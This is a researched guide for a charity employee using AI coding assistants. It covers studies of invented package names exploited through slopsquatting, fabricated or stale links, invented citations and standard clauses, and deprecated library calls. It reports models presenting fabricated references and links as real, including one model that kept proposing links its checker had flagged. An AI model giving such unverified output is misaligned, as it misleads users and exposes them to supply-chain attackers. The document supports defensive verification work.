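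This is called slopsquatting, from "slop", a slang word for poor AI output. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Slopsquatting is a newer form of typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular packages.

Churilov found that people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1 percent) within about six months. One had carried malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov didn't inspect the files in the other 22, so some of those may be harmful too. But honest developers may have chosen some of the names for the same reason a model did, because they sound plausible, and security researchers sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them.

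On 30 April 2026, Churilov accidentally published the list of names that all five models had invented, and it stayed public until November. This made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages attackers. During that time, people registered one of the 104 names in the corrected set and 24 of the 2,178 names outside it, or about 1% of each group. In a stricter comparison, they registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 similar names that four of the five models had invented.

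This is only weak evidence that publication is harmless. The groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1 percent to about 10.5 percent. An archived copy of the list had 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it. A widely shared list could have a different effect.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware, which the registries had removed by the time Churilov checked. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the packages with its own placeholders, so installing one should now do no harm. The other ten were on PyPI. Churilov considers all 23 natural targets for slopsquatting, but that seems more plausible for the PyPI names than for those that npm controls.

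If 5 percent of the packages a model mentions are invented, and someone registers 1.1 percent of those within six months, then roughly one mention in 1,800 leads to a package registered after a model invented its name. About one in 46,000 leads to the only such package known to have carried malware. Both figures hold only if models mention the registered names as often as other invented names, and they exclude malware that was already there when the models answered. The true risk could be several times higher, given the 22 packages that nobody inspected.

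Most invented packages will therefore only waste a newcomer's time. But one bad installation could expose every donor's details, and looking up a name takes less than a minute, so the employee should do it before running any installation command from a model. Finding the name in the registry doesn't show that the package is safe. Coding agents need particular care because they can run the command themselves. The employee can tell the agent to ask before installing anything.

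## Links to documentation pages

An overview ends with a list of documents to read, which for software are mostly pages in an online manual. Suppose the charity's employee asks a model for the manual page on blocking in DonorLink, the imaginary matching package, and the link it gives leads to an error page. The model may have invented the address, or the maintainers may have moved or deleted the page. If a program is checking the link, the site may also be rejecting automated visitors.

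### What an error can mean

A web server's reply includes a three-digit status code. Browsers often hide it, but link checkers show it.

| Reply | Usual meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Here is a page | Whether it is the page you asked for |
| 301 or 308 | The page has moved, and the browser goes to the new address | Whether the new page covers the same subject |
| 404 | There is no page at this address | Whether there ever was one |
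| 410 | The owner removed the page for good | Whether the content is now somewhere else |
| 401, 403 or 429 | You need to log in, the site blocks you, or you have sent too many requests | Whether the page exists |
| No such site | Nobody owns this site name, or the owner has let it lapse | Whether the site ever existed |

After a 404, the employee can look for an archived copy in the Wayback Machine, a free public archive of web pages. A copy is a sign that the link is stale, meaning the page used to exist at that address. The copy may be all the employee needs, and they can also search the current site for its title. If there is no copy, the model probably invented the address, but the archive doesn't cover the whole web. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) notes that a program querying the archive can also get an empty reply because a copy is temporarily inaccessible.

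Blocking is common. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages with a simple program, and 21.5 percent returned one of the three blocking codes. An automated browser got a 200 for 43.5 percent of those pages. So a link that a link checker reports as a 403 is worth opening yourself.

Some sites make the opposite mistake and return a 200 status code for pages that don't exist. Zhang tested 1,507 sites with addresses made of 16 random characters, and 13.1 percent of the sites that answered returned a 200. Most of the resulting pages were error messages, substitute pages such as the home page, or empty frames. A person would usually notice, but a program that reads only the status code would record a working link.

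### How often cited links fail

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (April 2026) applied the archive test to links that AI systems gave in response to two collections of questions, DRBench and ExpertQA. DRBench has 100 research tasks at about PhD level. Other researchers had already collected answers to these tasks, and Rao and colleagues checked 53,090 links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, for which three models with web search produced 168,021 links.

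Between 5 and 18 percent of links failed, depending on the system. Between 3 and 13 percent of all links both failed and had no archived copy, so the researchers counted them as fabricated. Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, fabricated 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for models that search and then answer directly.

The agents also gave many more links per question, but the longer lists weren't better. At these rates, a report with 100 links would contain about 11 fabricated ones, compared with one in a short answer with 20 links. A newcomer who takes a long list of sources as a sign of care will end up with more bad links.

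Failure rates also varied by field. These are the ExpertQA results for five of the 32 fields, and they include stale links:

| Field | All three models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.4% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 10.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| Psychology | 10.2% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Engineering and technology | 6.1% | 6.0% | 2.5% | 7.2% |
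| Business | 5.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |

Link failure rates often depended more on the model than on the field. In medicine, Claude's links failed more than three times as often as Gemini's. Rao and colleagues suggest that links to medical pages often fail because organisations keep updating and moving the pages, but that doesn't explain why Gemini's links failed so much less often on the same questions.

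The ExpertQA figures may reflect the search tools more than the models. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers took these links from the search tools' records, not from the text of the answers. A model is very unlikely to have invented an address that its search tool returned. If such a link fails and has no archived copy, it seems more likely that the page was real and the archive missed it. The DRBench links came from the answers, so those results are better evidence of fabrication.

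### What stale links reveal about retrieval

The share of failed links that once worked is a clue to where a system gets its addresses. Search indexes always contain some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from search results should pass on a few stale links. A model that composes addresses from familiar patterns will mostly produce ones that never existed.

Rao and colleagues found that every failed link from some systems counted as fabricated, while a substantial share of the failed links from others had archived copies, which the researchers took as a sign that those systems had retrieved pages. They left three further systems out of the study because all the links from those systems counted as fabricated, which suggested that they had not searched the web.

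Whether a failed link is stale or fabricated is limited evidence of whether the model ran a search. A model can memorise a real address in training and repeat it after the page has gone. A system whose failed links are all fabricated may still have retrieved every one of its working links. For a single answer, it is more informative to check whether the model ran a search and whether the link appears in the results.

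### Is the fabrication rate a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for the failure rate, because they didn't count 403 replies as failures and a few of those pages may really be gone. But the fabrication rate could be too high, because they count a real page as fabricated if it disappeared before the archive copied it.

Suppose *F* links are fabricated and *S* are stale, and the archive has copies of a share *c* of the stale pages. Ignoring other errors, the test counts as fabricated

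*F* + (1 − *c*) × *S*

If four links in 100 are fabricated, six are stale, and the archive has copies of four of the stale pages, the test counts six links as fabricated instead of four. The error is probably larger for obscure pages, such as those deep in a small project's manual. Checking how many of the working links have archived copies would give an estimate of *c*.

Other errors make the measured rate of invented links too low. An invented address counts as a working link if the site returns a 200 status for every request, and it isn't counted as a failure if the site blocks automated requests. The archive may also have a copy of an unrelated page that once used the same address.

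To support their claim that their fabrication rate is a conservative lower bound, Rao and colleagues opened 600 links of uncertain status in an automated browser and found that 89 percent were live or merely blocked. Leaving out uncertain links therefore hides few dead pages, but the check didn't measure how many real pages the archive missed, so the rate is better read as an estimate that could be too high or too low. Amani and colleagues used much the same test and found a rate of 1 to 2 percent in real conversations. They also call their rate a conservative lower bound, but add that links without an archived copy are "likely, rather than definitively" fabricated.

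### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues turned their test into a free Python package called urlhealth. As PyPI's *urlhealth* page explains, the package requests an address and gives one of four verdicts:

- live, if the reply is 200
- dead, if the reply is 404 and the Wayback Machine has a copy
- likely hallucinated, if the reply is 404 and there is no copy
- unknown, for any other reply or a failed connection

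If a model invents the whole site name, the connection fails and the verdict under the last rule is "unknown", even though a nonexistent site is one of the clearer signs of an invented link.

The researchers then let three models use urlhealth while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions, so the models could replace bad links before finishing. The share of failed links in the final answers fell by a factor of 6 to 79, to under 1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed at most two rounds of checking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically needed four, mainly because it had more links to check.

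Those factors don't apply to the failure rates given earlier, because the starting rates in this experiment use a different definition of failure. The main tables count every error code except 403, while urlhealth counts only 404. The final rate was about 0.6 percent for all three models. Compared with the main ExpertQA rates of 4.2 to 9.4 percent, that would be an improvement of roughly 7 to 16 times, though this comparison mixes the two definitions.

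Between 10 and 20 percent of the links the models proposed were "unknown". In the browser check, 11 percent of such links were dead. If the same rate holds here, another 1 to 2 percent of the proposed links are dead without the tool reporting it, but the improvement is still large.

A model may check its links and still not act on the results. In an earlier trial, the small model GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that urlhealth had already flagged. After up to 14 rounds, 48 fabricated links remained, and 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers failed. An employee who asks a coding agent to check its links should therefore also ask for each link's result, and open a few to see whether the results are right.

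### Ahrefs's count

In *New Study*, published by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, Law (2025) checked about 16 million links from more ordinary use of AI assistants, using two methods. For links that people clicked, Law used visitor data from websites and counted a page as missing if its title contained "404" or "not found". For links that assistants cited, whether or not anyone clicked them, Law looked up the latest status code in the database of Ahrefs's crawler, a program that visits web pages. Law also applied both tests to Google's search results.

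| Source of the link | Missing, clicked links | Missing, cited links |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.01% | 2.38% |
| Claude | 0.58% | not tested |
| Copilot | 0.34% | 0.54% |
| Perplexity | 0.31% | 0.87% |
| Gemini | 0.21% | 0.86% |
| Mistral | 0.12% | not tested |
| Google Search | 0.15% | 0.84% |

In the headline, Law reports that assistants send people to missing pages 2.87 times as often as Google does. That figure gives all six assistants equal weight, although ChatGPT accounts for four fifths of the clicked links. Of all the clicked links from the assistants, 0.88 percent led to missing pages, nearly six times Google's rate.

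Perplexity and Gemini cited dead links about as often as Google did, and Copilot cited them less often. Law suggests that Perplexity and Gemini take their links from Google's index and so inherit its dead pages. ChatGPT's rate was about 1.5 percentage points higher than Google's, so it may be inventing some links as well as citing pages that have gone offline, but the count doesn't distinguish the two.

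The second test probably misses most invented links because it covers only addresses in the crawler's database, and a page that never existed is unlikely to be there. About a third of the cited links were missing from the database, but so were a third of Google's results, so a link's absence is weak evidence that it was invented.

These figures come from Ahrefs, which sells tools to people who care about traffic to their websites. However, Law points out that assistants brought only about 0.25 percent of an average site's traffic and concludes that the problem is small for site owners, which does little to help Ahrefs sell its tools.

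Ahrefs's rates are far below those of Rao and colleagues, partly because the two studies count different things. The first Ahrefs test counted links that people clicked during ordinary use, while DRBench consists of difficult research tasks that call for many obscure sources. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models seem to do better even on research tasks. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a search tool and had them write reports with links. For the 11 commercial models, between 94 and 100 percent of the links worked, with GPT-5.4 at 100 percent after rounding. Blocked pages counted as failures, so the true rates may be higher. They didn't look for archived copies, so it's unclear whether the remaining failures were stale or fabricated links. A working link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

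### Invented site names

Most bad links waste a minute or two. A link with an invented domain name is riskier, because anyone can register the name and put anything there, as slopsquatters do with invented package names.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two small commercial models from 2025 for web addresses connected with 913 well-known brands. The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, and Unit 42 reports that these included about 250,000 unregistered site names. It watched for new registrations and found several cases in which criminals registered one of these names and put up a fake site, sometimes more than a month after a model had first produced the name.

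The attackers may not have gotten the names from a model. In one case, a criminal registered a name 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. People and models may combine a brand with the same obvious words.

The size of the problem is also unclear. Unit 42 wrote its prompts to provoke inventions, so its rates don't apply to ordinary questions. Its counts are inconsistent too. It says only about 87,600 of the addresses had an invented main site name, too few to yield 250,000 unregistered ones. Unit 42 is also part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such sites.

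Li and Gao analysed answers from four GPT and Llama models in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025). They found invented site names and invented accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub in every programming language they tested. The models invented more when asked to recommend outside components, which is what a newcomer asks for.

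A GitHub link includes the name of the account that owns the code, which is hard to guess. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models answering from memory named the wrong owner for 92 percent of recent trending projects. The employee should therefore take the link to a package's code or manual from its registry page, not from a model's memory, especially before downloading anything or entering a password.

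### Software documentation

Nobody appears to have published a failure rate specifically for links to software documentation. The closest study, *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,520 links that Bing Copilot and Google's Gemini gave for programming tasks. Many of Gemini's links led to official documentation, such as the Python manual. The published results group unreachable pages with pages that contain no code. This category made up 50 percent of Gemini's Java links, but that figure gives little indication of how many links were dead, because a useful page of explanation without code would also count.

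The 6.1 percent failure rate for engineering and technology in ExpertQA is at best a rough guide, because that field is much broader than software and the links came from search tools.

Anecdotal evidence suggests that models guess the addresses of manual pages. Sandbox0's *AI Hallucinated Links* (2026) describes AI agents requesting pages such as `/docs/quickstart` from the company's website, which had documentation on those subjects at other addresses. Companies that host documentation for other firms probably have better data. GitBook's *What does “Page not found” mean in insights?* explains that GitBook, one such host, shows site owners which missing pages people tried to visit and how many visitors each broken link had. If a host published totals for visitors sent to missing pages by AI assistants, they would give some indication of how often models supply wrong addresses.

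Any such rate would need a baseline, because links that people write also decay. *9.6 Million Links in Source Code Comments* (2019) estimates that, among links in code comments that pointed to rarely linked sites, between 32 and 42 percent were dead or inaccessible. A small project's manual may well be on such a site.

Link checkers also can't detect when a link leads to an outdated software manual. Old versions often stay online, so the link returns a 200 and leads to a real page with the wrong instructions. Cloudflare's *Redirects for AI Training enforces canonical content* (2026) says that the company keeps the manual for version 1 of one of its tools online, with a notice that it is out of date. AI companies' crawlers don't reliably follow the signals pointing them to the current manual.

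The employee can avoid much of this by asking for less of the address. If each part of DonorLink's address again has a 70 percent chance of being right, the model will get the three-part site name right about 34 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the full address. Better still, the employee can ask, "What is the manual's page on blocking called, and which section is it in?", then open the manual from the registry page and look for that title in the table of contents. Even a wrong link can help if it leads to the right site. Sentry, for example, links to its site index from its documentation's error page.

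## References to papers and standards

You don't need a working link to find a paper, because a reference identifies it in several ways at once. The reference to Fellegi and Sunter's paper, for example, has these parts:

| Part | In this reference | What a model could work out without remembering it |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Ivan P. Fellegi and Alan B. Sunter | Nothing |
| Title | "A Theory for Record Linkage" | The last two words, from the subject |
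| Venue | *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, volume 64, issue 328, pages 1183–1210 | A likely journal, and the volume if it has the year |
| Year | 1969 | A rough period |
| DOI | 10.1080/01621459.1969.10501049 | Everything except the last eight digits, if it has the journal and year |

A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper. In a DOI that starts with 10.1080/01621459.1969, 10.1080 is the publisher's prefix, 01621459 is the journal's serial number and 1969 is the year. The last eight digits, which come after the year, can't be worked out from the rest of the reference. If a model gets one wrong, the DOI either fails or leads to another paper.

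### Invented papers and wrong details

Suppose a model recommends "Practical Blocking for Donor Records" by Fellegi and Sunter. They wrote no such paper, so a search for the title will probably turn up nothing. If the model instead recommends "A Theory for Record Linkage" by Fellegi and Holt, the paper is real but the co-author is wrong. A model could easily make this mistake, because Fellegi wrote another well-known paper with Holt in the same journal.

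Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, calls invented works "ghost references". He doesn't use the term for a real paper cited with a slightly wrong year. Such small errors often come from the sources themselves, for example when Google Scholar merges two versions of a paper.

Wrong details are harder to notice than an invented paper because a search for the title succeeds. The employee finds the paper, sees Fellegi's name at the top and has no reason to compare the rest. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) reports that experts assessing answers from a scholarly question-answering system rarely caught wrong citation details, and then only by chance, as when one expert saw a mistake in their own name. Once they had a list of error types to look for, most of them found some. The system had also referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and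 to table 19 in a paper with four tables.

A wrong co-author matters little if the employee only wants to read the paper, but it matters more if they copy the reference into a report. A wrong DOI matters more if they follow it instead of searching for the title.

### Ten models and 69,557 references

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-sized models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The prompts asked for at least eight papers per topic and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed. The models couldn't search, and each received every prompt three times.

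A program looked up the references in three databases of scholarly papers and scored the best match from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year

Naser counted anything below 80 as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11.4 to 56.8 percent. With a looser threshold of 65, the range was 9.3 to 23.8 percent. These are five of the ten models:

| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
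|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser threshold probably gives a better estimate of how many cited papers don't exist. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 of them. Across all ten models, the looser threshold lowers the hallucination rate from 42 to 17 percent, so more than half of the "hallucinated" references were probably real papers with wrong details.

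The audit's table may also understate how often models hallucinate references from memory, because its rates may include answers to prompts that gave the models a list of papers to choose from. Naser reports that 74.1 percent of references were hallucinated when the prompt asked for recent papers and 55.0 percent when it asked for influential ones. Both figures are above the overall 42 percent, so unless one of these figures is wrong, the total must include references from other prompts. The only other prompts that asked for references were the ones that supplied a list.

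Naser's control prompts told models not to cite anything, and the models gave no references in 3,030 answers. Naser also concludes from this that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them, but the result mostly shows that the models followed the instruction.

### Agreement and repetition

The audit's findings on agreement are more useful to a newcomer. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5 percent matched a real paper, compared with 87.4 percent of titles from two models and 95.6 percent of titles from three or more. Asking one model repeatedly also helped. Titles that appeared in only one of three runs were real 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for titles that appeared in at least two.

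Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that a software package exists than that a paper does, because several models can independently invent the same package name from two or three obvious words. They are less likely to invent the same ten-word paper title.

Keeping only the titles that models agree on favours famous papers. The real papers that Naser's models cited typically had several hundred citations or more, while 50 to 100 is usual in those fields. A sound but little-known paper on matching donor records might come up only once and be thrown out. Agreement on a title is also no evidence that the authors and DOI are right.

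It's better to repeat the question in a new conversation, because a model can copy from its own earlier answers. In the multi-turn test *HalluHard* (2026), GPT-5 gave 299 wrong references in its first answers and repeated 16 of them later in the same conversations.

### Right first author, invented co-authors

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested a wider range of models, including some large ones from 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without searching. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was fabricated.

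Of 24,518 responses, 55.4 percent named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. Another 30.9 percent named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, and 12.0 percent named a real paper without a correct identifier. In the remaining 1.7 percent, the model declined to answer. Only 14.9 percent of responses had every detail right.

Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 percent for Ministral 3B, a very small model. But Opus 4.8 declined to give references 52.1 percent of the time, and 21.3 percent of those it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, and its fabrication rate was 13.0 percent.

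When a model found a real paper and a working identifier, it nearly always had the journal (97.1 percent) and the year (95.8 percent) right too. The author list was right in only 51.7 percent of cases. Typically, the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. Models that were equally good at finding papers differed greatly in this respect:

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, among those | Every detail right, all responses |
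|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

Chen and colleagues had also found that the author field was the least accurate in all nine of their models. Papers, talks and web pages often shorten a reference to "Fellegi et al.", which may be why models learn the first author's name better than the others.

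Some wrong identifiers led to unrelated work. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, but the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Someone who checked only whether the identifier worked would have accepted the reference.

### Asking for more references, or newer ones

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. With no requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims instead. Because the study had only 36 documents across four systems and several sets of instructions, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

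A larger experiment on older models shows that the share of references that can be confirmed depends on what the prompt requires. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models 144 questions and checked 17,443 references. When the prompt restricted references to a range of years, usually about the last five, the share that a program could confirm fell from 38 to 12 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 24 to 2 percent for GPT-4o. The models almost always gave years within the range, so the references appeared to meet the requirement.

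Asking for a survey with eight references instead of five raised Claude Sonnet's share to 48 percent. The other three models didn't improve, and the smallest two did worse. So asking for more papers isn't always harmful, but asking for recent ones is risky if the model can't search. The employee could ask the model for the standard works on record linkage from memory, then search for anything from the past few years.

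### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the difference comes from how researchers score a match. Suppose a reference has the right title, journal and year but invented authors and a wrong DOI. Naser's formula gives it 60 + 0 + 20 = 80, just enough to count as real. Zhao, Tang and Qian give the title a weight of 0.60, authors 0.20, year 0.15 and venue 0.05, and they require 0.85. The same reference scores 0.80, so it counts as "unresolved". Topaz and colleagues would call it a partial match.

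Naser's formula can also be too strict. If a model gives the right authors and year but leaves out a subtitle that makes up half the title's words, the score is 30 + 20 + 20 = 70, which counts as hallucinated. Most readers would consider the omission much less serious than inventing all the authors.

Depending on the model and prompt, 36 to 61 percent of references were "unresolved". Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 were still unclear. A study that counts all unresolved references as real will therefore report a much lower fabrication rate than one that counts them all as fabricated.

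The rate of hallucinated references also varies by field. In Naser's audit, 26.6 percent of references in AI were hallucinated, compared with 50.1 percent in structural engineering. AI researchers post most of their papers free online, while structural engineers publish more in subscription journals, so models have probably been trained on less of their work.

Even with web search, models also give more accurate references for older and more famous papers, which appear more often in training text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for full references. The models got 92.7 percent of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0 percent for rarely cited ones and 65.0 percent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy fell most for page numbers,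 from 93 percent for highly cited papers to 41 percent for recent ones.

Fellegi and Sunter's paper is therefore an easy case, and a recent comparison of matching software would be harder. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models also favour highly cited papers more strongly than human authors do, so a newcomer who asks for any good paper will tend to get an easy case.

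Larger models usually do better. Whenever Topaz and colleagues tested models of different sizes from one developer, the smallest found the fewest real papers. For example, Llama 4 Scout gave a real paper with a working identifier in 2.2 percent of responses, compared with 36.5 percent for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models aren't always better, though. In Naser's audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher hallucination rate than Haiku 3.5 at both thresholds.

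### Invented references in print

Authors don't catch all fabricated references before publication. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for them among 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

The researchers searched for each title in two large databases and found a match for 95.1 percent. They used a small language model to remove references to things like websites and to repair badly extracted titles. Then they looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

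Some real works still remain unmatched, so the researchers didn't count every unmatched title as invented. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They used that earlier level as a baseline and took the increase above it as their estimate of hallucinated references. By August 2025, the estimate was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

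The method can't identify which references are invented, and its estimate would also include unmatched titles from any other cause that grew after 2022. But papers whose wording suggests more AI use also had more unmatched references. The estimate leaves out real titles with wrong authors, and it counts an unmatched title as real if Google Scholar lists several papers that cite it. An invented reference that other authors have copied could therefore be counted as real, so the true number may well be higher.

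Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there.

These rates are far lower than those in the audits, presumably because people add most references themselves and remove some of the bad ones. The employee still shouldn't treat a Google Scholar entry alone as proof that a paper exists, because a growing number of nonexistent papers have entries there as a result of other papers citing them.

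### Copying the record instead of rewriting it

Once a model has identified the right paper, it doesn't need to write the reference itself. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) presents a tool that lets a model search DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The model chooses a paper and passes its DBLP key to the tool. The tool then fetches the record and saves it directly to a file, so the model never copies the author names or page numbers.

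Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague requests, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search alone, 28.2 percent of the references were perfect. When the model searched DBLP but wrote the references itself, 47.1 percent were perfect, and most of the remaining errors were missing details. When the tool copied the records, 82.7 percent were perfect.

In the web-search condition, the model sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names, such as changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. Copying prevents this, but it doesn't help if the model chooses the wrong paper, which happened in about 16 percent of cases with the tool. Some requests fitted several papers, and the model couldn't ask which one was meant. The employee can avoid most of these mistakes by checking the title and abstract before saving the record.

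The other test of database records, by Rao and Callison-Burch, used BibTeX, a text format for storing references. With web search alone, the models got every detail right in only 50.9 percent of entries. The researchers then fetched records with clibib, a program that draws on publishers' and library databases, and asked the models to correct their entries. This raised the figure to 78.3 percent and introduced errors into only 0.8 percent of the details that had been right. When two of the models called clibib themselves while searching, they introduced errors into 4.8 percent of such details.

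The improvement is probably smaller in practice. The researchers looked up each record using the correct web address or DOI from their own data, which a person asking for a reference may not have. They had also used clibib to build much of the answer key. They checked only the first author's surname, so an entry with invented co-authors could count as fully correct.

Both experiments still suggest that it's better to take a reference from a database than from a model's answer. Supplying the details and asking the model to format them is less safe. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) gave models everything they needed to write legal citations, and the most accurate model's incorrect citations needed an average of 21 single-character changes. The employee can instead open the paper's page on the journal's website and export the citation there.

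### Standards and clause numbers

Engineers often need a standard, or one clause of it, more than a paper. There seem to be no published figures on how often models invent standards, clause numbers or RFC numbers. (RFCs are the numbered documents that specify many of the internet's protocols.) The closest evidence comes from building codes and law.

In *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had architects and fire engineers judge answers about Hong Kong's fire safety code from four commercial model set-ups and one small open model. Average accuracy was between about 57 and 65 percent. The marking scheme gave 80 percent to an answer that cited a real but irrelevant clause and 30 percent to one with fabricated content. The averages combine these with other errors, so they don't show how often the models made up a clause.

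In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that o3 and GPT-4o cited in their answers, and found that 14.8 percent of the references to laws and 66.9 percent of the references to precedents were false. Both models are now well out of date.

The best current models rarely invent sections of law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions, both from memory and with a search tool. One of the best models invented no sections in 6,157 citations and another invented only one in 4,940 citations, while weaker models invented many. With the search tool, the best commercial models found most of the sections that the court had relied on, but about half of what they cited was not among those sections. Much of it was related law,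 so it wasn't necessarily wrong.

These results may not apply to engineering standards. Many standards are sold by the copy, so their clauses probably appear less often in training text than laws, which governments publish for free and lawyers quote frequently.

A wrong number can also lead to a real document. RFC 4180, for example, describes CSV files, the plain-text tables the charity probably uses for its donor lists. If a model swaps two digits and gives RFC 4810, the employee will find a document about long-term archives. Nearly every number up to the latest RFC belongs to some document, so finding a document under a number is very weak evidence that the number is right.

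The edition also matters. In the Thai study, 67 percent of Supreme Court decisions cited law that has since changed, sometimes under the same section number. Clauses in standards can also move or change between editions, so the employee should ask for a standard's title and year as well as its number, and for the heading of any clause. If the number and title don't match in the publisher's catalogue, the model got at least one of them wrong.

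## Library details that are out of date

A model can describe a function exactly as an old manual did and still give wrong instructions, because the library has since changed. Maintainers rename functions, move them and change their *parameters*, the named values that a program passes to a function. They often *deprecate* the old form first (advise people to stop using it) and may remove it in a later version.

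### A chart that still looks right

The Python library seaborn draws violin plots, which show how a set of numbers is spread out as a smooth outline. A setting called the bandwidth controls the smoothing. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked GPT-4o-mini for a violin plot with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5, using seaborn 0.13.0. The model wrote:

`sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)`

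Writing `bw=1.5` in seaborn was normal until September 2023, when version 0.13.0 deprecated `bw` and introduced `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. That version prints a warning but still draws the chart, treating `bw=1.5` as `bw_method=1.5`, so someone in a hurry may not notice a problem. According to the warning, the call will fail from version 0.15.0.

Updating the call means choosing between two replacements that do different things. `bw_method=1.5` sets the smoothing factor itself, while `bw_adjust=1.5` multiplies the factor that seaborn would have chosen. For 100 data points, seaborn's default factor is 100^(−1/5), or about 0.4, so `bw_adjust` gives a factor of 0.6. The model's code gives 1.5, which is two and a half times as much smoothing, but either chart would look plausible to a newcomer.

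### Old code in the training data

A model's training data doesn't include library changes made after its cutoff. The model can also get earlier changes wrong, because when a new version comes out, nearly all existing code uses older ones, and many projects upgrade slowly. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 lists of required packages from public projects. Many projects required versions well behind the latest, some of them several years old.

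Old code can cause mistakes even when newer code is more common. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched public Python code for 145 deprecated functions and their replacements, and found 9,022 pieces of code that used the old form and 19,103 that used the new one. They cut off each piece just before that call and asked seven models to write the next line.

When the models used either the old function or its replacement, it was the old one 25 to 37 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, 37.4 percent, but it used one of the two functions in only 13.2 percent of its completions, so about 5 percent of all its completions used the deprecated one. People still quote the 37.4 percent figure, and *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) incorrectly gives it as the share of all GPT-3.5's predictions that were deprecated.

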